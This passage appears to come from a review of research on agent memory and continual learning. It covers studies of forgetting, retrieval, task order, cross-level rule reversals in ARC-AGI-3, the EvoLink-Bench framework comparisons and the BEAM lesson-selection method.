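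Agents can also lose old rules when the tasks change. When the compound stream moved from databases to requests, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034. Its four-point gain on the Formula 1 database had disappeared by the end. In the domain stream, GEPA added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and the agent forgot nothing. GEPA had no instruction to do this and didn't do it reliably.

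Shuffling the tasks didn't solve the problem. When tasks from the compound stream's four groups came in random order, GEPA's final gain was 0.9 points, compared with 5.8 when they came in blocks. ReasoningBank's final gain hardly changed, at 2.3 points in random order and 2.8 in blocks.

ReasoningBank did well when the domains were far apart. Once the store held lessons from a domain, the agent never retrieved lessons from other domains for tasks in that domain, and its scores on earlier domains didn't fall. Until the store held such lessons, the agent always retrieved something irrelevant, because the system returns the closest entry even when the match is poor. This lowered its scores by up to 3.5 points.

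### A direction that reverses at the next level

Sometimes the general rule stays the same and only a value in it changes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines this in the files of an agent playing the benchmark's 25 games. Each game has several levels, and the agent gets no instructions. It keeps what it learns in scripts and notes and can search a complete log of its moves.

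In one game, the player must bring two markers together using mirrored controls. The action that brings them together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the effect reverses again on level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 applied the level 4 rule on level 5, where it failed. The rule was true on level 4, so more evidence from that level wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

One run corrected the value in its script, reused it on level 6 and failed again. The other two runs made the direction a parameter that the agent had to supply before the script could run. On level 6, they tried both directions and found the right one within a few moves. Their scripts still contained everything that held across levels, but the agent now had to work out the direction on each level.

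In all three runs, the agent recorded the direction as a fact about each level and the reversal as a correction, but never noted that the direction needed checking every time. In another game, the agent switched from a correct description of the player to a wrong one, then back. Both descriptions stayed in the notes, 65 lines apart, and the agent marked neither as withdrawn.

This evidence comes from one game in three runs, and nobody tested the repair by adding or removing it. The mistake can't have done much harm, since the run that never adopted the parameter cleared all 183 levels and had the best overall score. A run with a smaller Qwen model made the opposite change in a different game, replacing a step-size parameter with a table of fixed values.

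The agents mostly handled new levels by discarding their old work rather than building up a growing library of skills. Across seven runs with three models, they abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a level change. Of 630 cases where one script called another, only 33 involved scripts from different levels. The agents could discard old scripts because the log let them rebuild anything they needed.

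### Tasks that depend on earlier tasks

Most of these tests use tasks that an agent could solve even with an empty store. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses streams of tasks in which later tasks can depend on earlier ones. In the knowledge streams, a user might explain a standard for grading evidence, correct part of it later, and then ask the agent to recall it. Typically 19 other tasks come between the explanation and the recall. In the skill streams, the agent practises a skill such as data analysis on a few tasks and then gets a new task of the same kind.

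The researchers ran five agent frameworks with each of three models, under three conditions. The first erased the agent's files and memory before each task, the second kept them but allowed no learning updates, and the third kept them and turned on the framework's own update procedure.

On the knowledge streams, keeping earlier material helped in all 15 combinations of framework and model, by 0.4 to 36.4 points. This is expected, since some of those tasks can't be done without an earlier explanation. On the skill streams, keeping earlier material helped in only 9 of the 15 combinations.

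The benefit of the updates is much harder to establish. For two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, the researchers also recorded whether each agent's memory had changed. Only two frameworks, Prime Agent and Adaptive Auto-Harness, saved any changes. The others either had no update procedure or had one that saved nothing, so they serve as an unplanned control group.

| | Comparisons that improved with updates on | Average change |
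| --- | --- | --- |
| Frameworks that saved changes | 6 of 8 | +3.0 points |
| Frameworks that saved none | 9 of 12 | +3.7 points |

The frameworks that saved nothing improved slightly more than the others. One of them, Hermes, scored 13.9 points higher on the skill streams with DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no recorded change to its memory. Such gains must come from something other than learning, perhaps chance or differences between software versions. Chen, Lu and colleagues mixed several versions and didn't equalise budgets, and they warn against attributing these differences to learning.

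With the third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, results on the skill streams varied widely by domain. On tasks using D3, a tool for building interactive charts, three frameworks scored 22 to 28 points higher with updates switched on. But one of the three, Codex, scored 17.5 points lower with updates on when predicting who survived the Titanic. Codex gained 3.5 points across all the skill tasks, but lost 1.7 points when the D3 tasks were excluded. It improved in 10 of the 24 skill streams, got worse in 8 and stayed level in 6. Adaptive Auto-Harness improved in 15 of the 24. Prime Agent improved in only 8 of them, though it improved in 19 of 20 knowledge streams.

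### Task order and the choice of entries

Task order can also change the results. Wei and colleagues ran the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks from easy to hard and then from hard to easy. With a simple method that retrieves similar past runs, the average success rate was 57% when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard ones did. With ReMem, which also lets the agent discard retrieved runs that look unhelpful, the rates were 77% and 81%. The researchers suggest that solutions to hard tasks transfer better. An agent that starts with the hard tasks also has more stored experience when it reaches the easy ones, where a little help may be enough.

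Discarding entries mattered more when the store also held failed runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on ALFWorld, the simple method's success rate fell from 59% in the main experiment to 25% when failures were stored too, while ReMem's fell from 66% to 57%. The prompt stated whether each past run had succeeded, so labelling failures doesn't always prevent them from doing harm. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the simple method did no worse on ALFWorld, though it fell from 46% to 27% on ScienceWorld.

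BEAM, described in *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries to learn which stored lessons help with which tasks. A small model reads the task and a lesson, then estimates the chance that the lesson will help and how certain that estimate is. The certainty matters because a lesson that helped in its only try has much weaker evidence behind it than one that helped in 97 of 100. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the best estimates for the two are 67% and 96%, and the first is far less certain. BEAM draws a random value from each lesson's range of plausible chances and picks the lessons with the highest draws, so it still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

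After the task, BEAM repeats it with one lesson left out at a time. A lesson gets credit if the agent succeeds with all the lessons but fails without that one, and blame if the agent fails with all of them but succeeds without it. The small model trains on these results, so BEAM isn't purely an external store, although the model that does the tasks stays fixed.

BEAM beat an agent without memory by an average of 5.2 points across five benchmarks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and by 6.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On difficult science questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, its lead was generally larger in the later stages of the question stream. Easier questions in the final stage wouldn't alone explain the larger lead, because the agent without memory answered the same questions. Other memory methods improved scores less consistently and sometimes did worse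 than no memory.

This is among the better evidence for gains that grow with experience, but it is thin. The science stream has 198 questions in four stages, so one answer changes a stage's score by two points, and Xu and colleagues caution that the trend may partly reflect small samples and differences in difficulty. Each stream also stays within one benchmark. In the only test across two benchmarks, they trained the small model on MATH-500 and then used it on harder competition problems. The trained model gave the agent an early lead over a version that started from scratch, but by the last third of the problems the two were gaining about the same amount.
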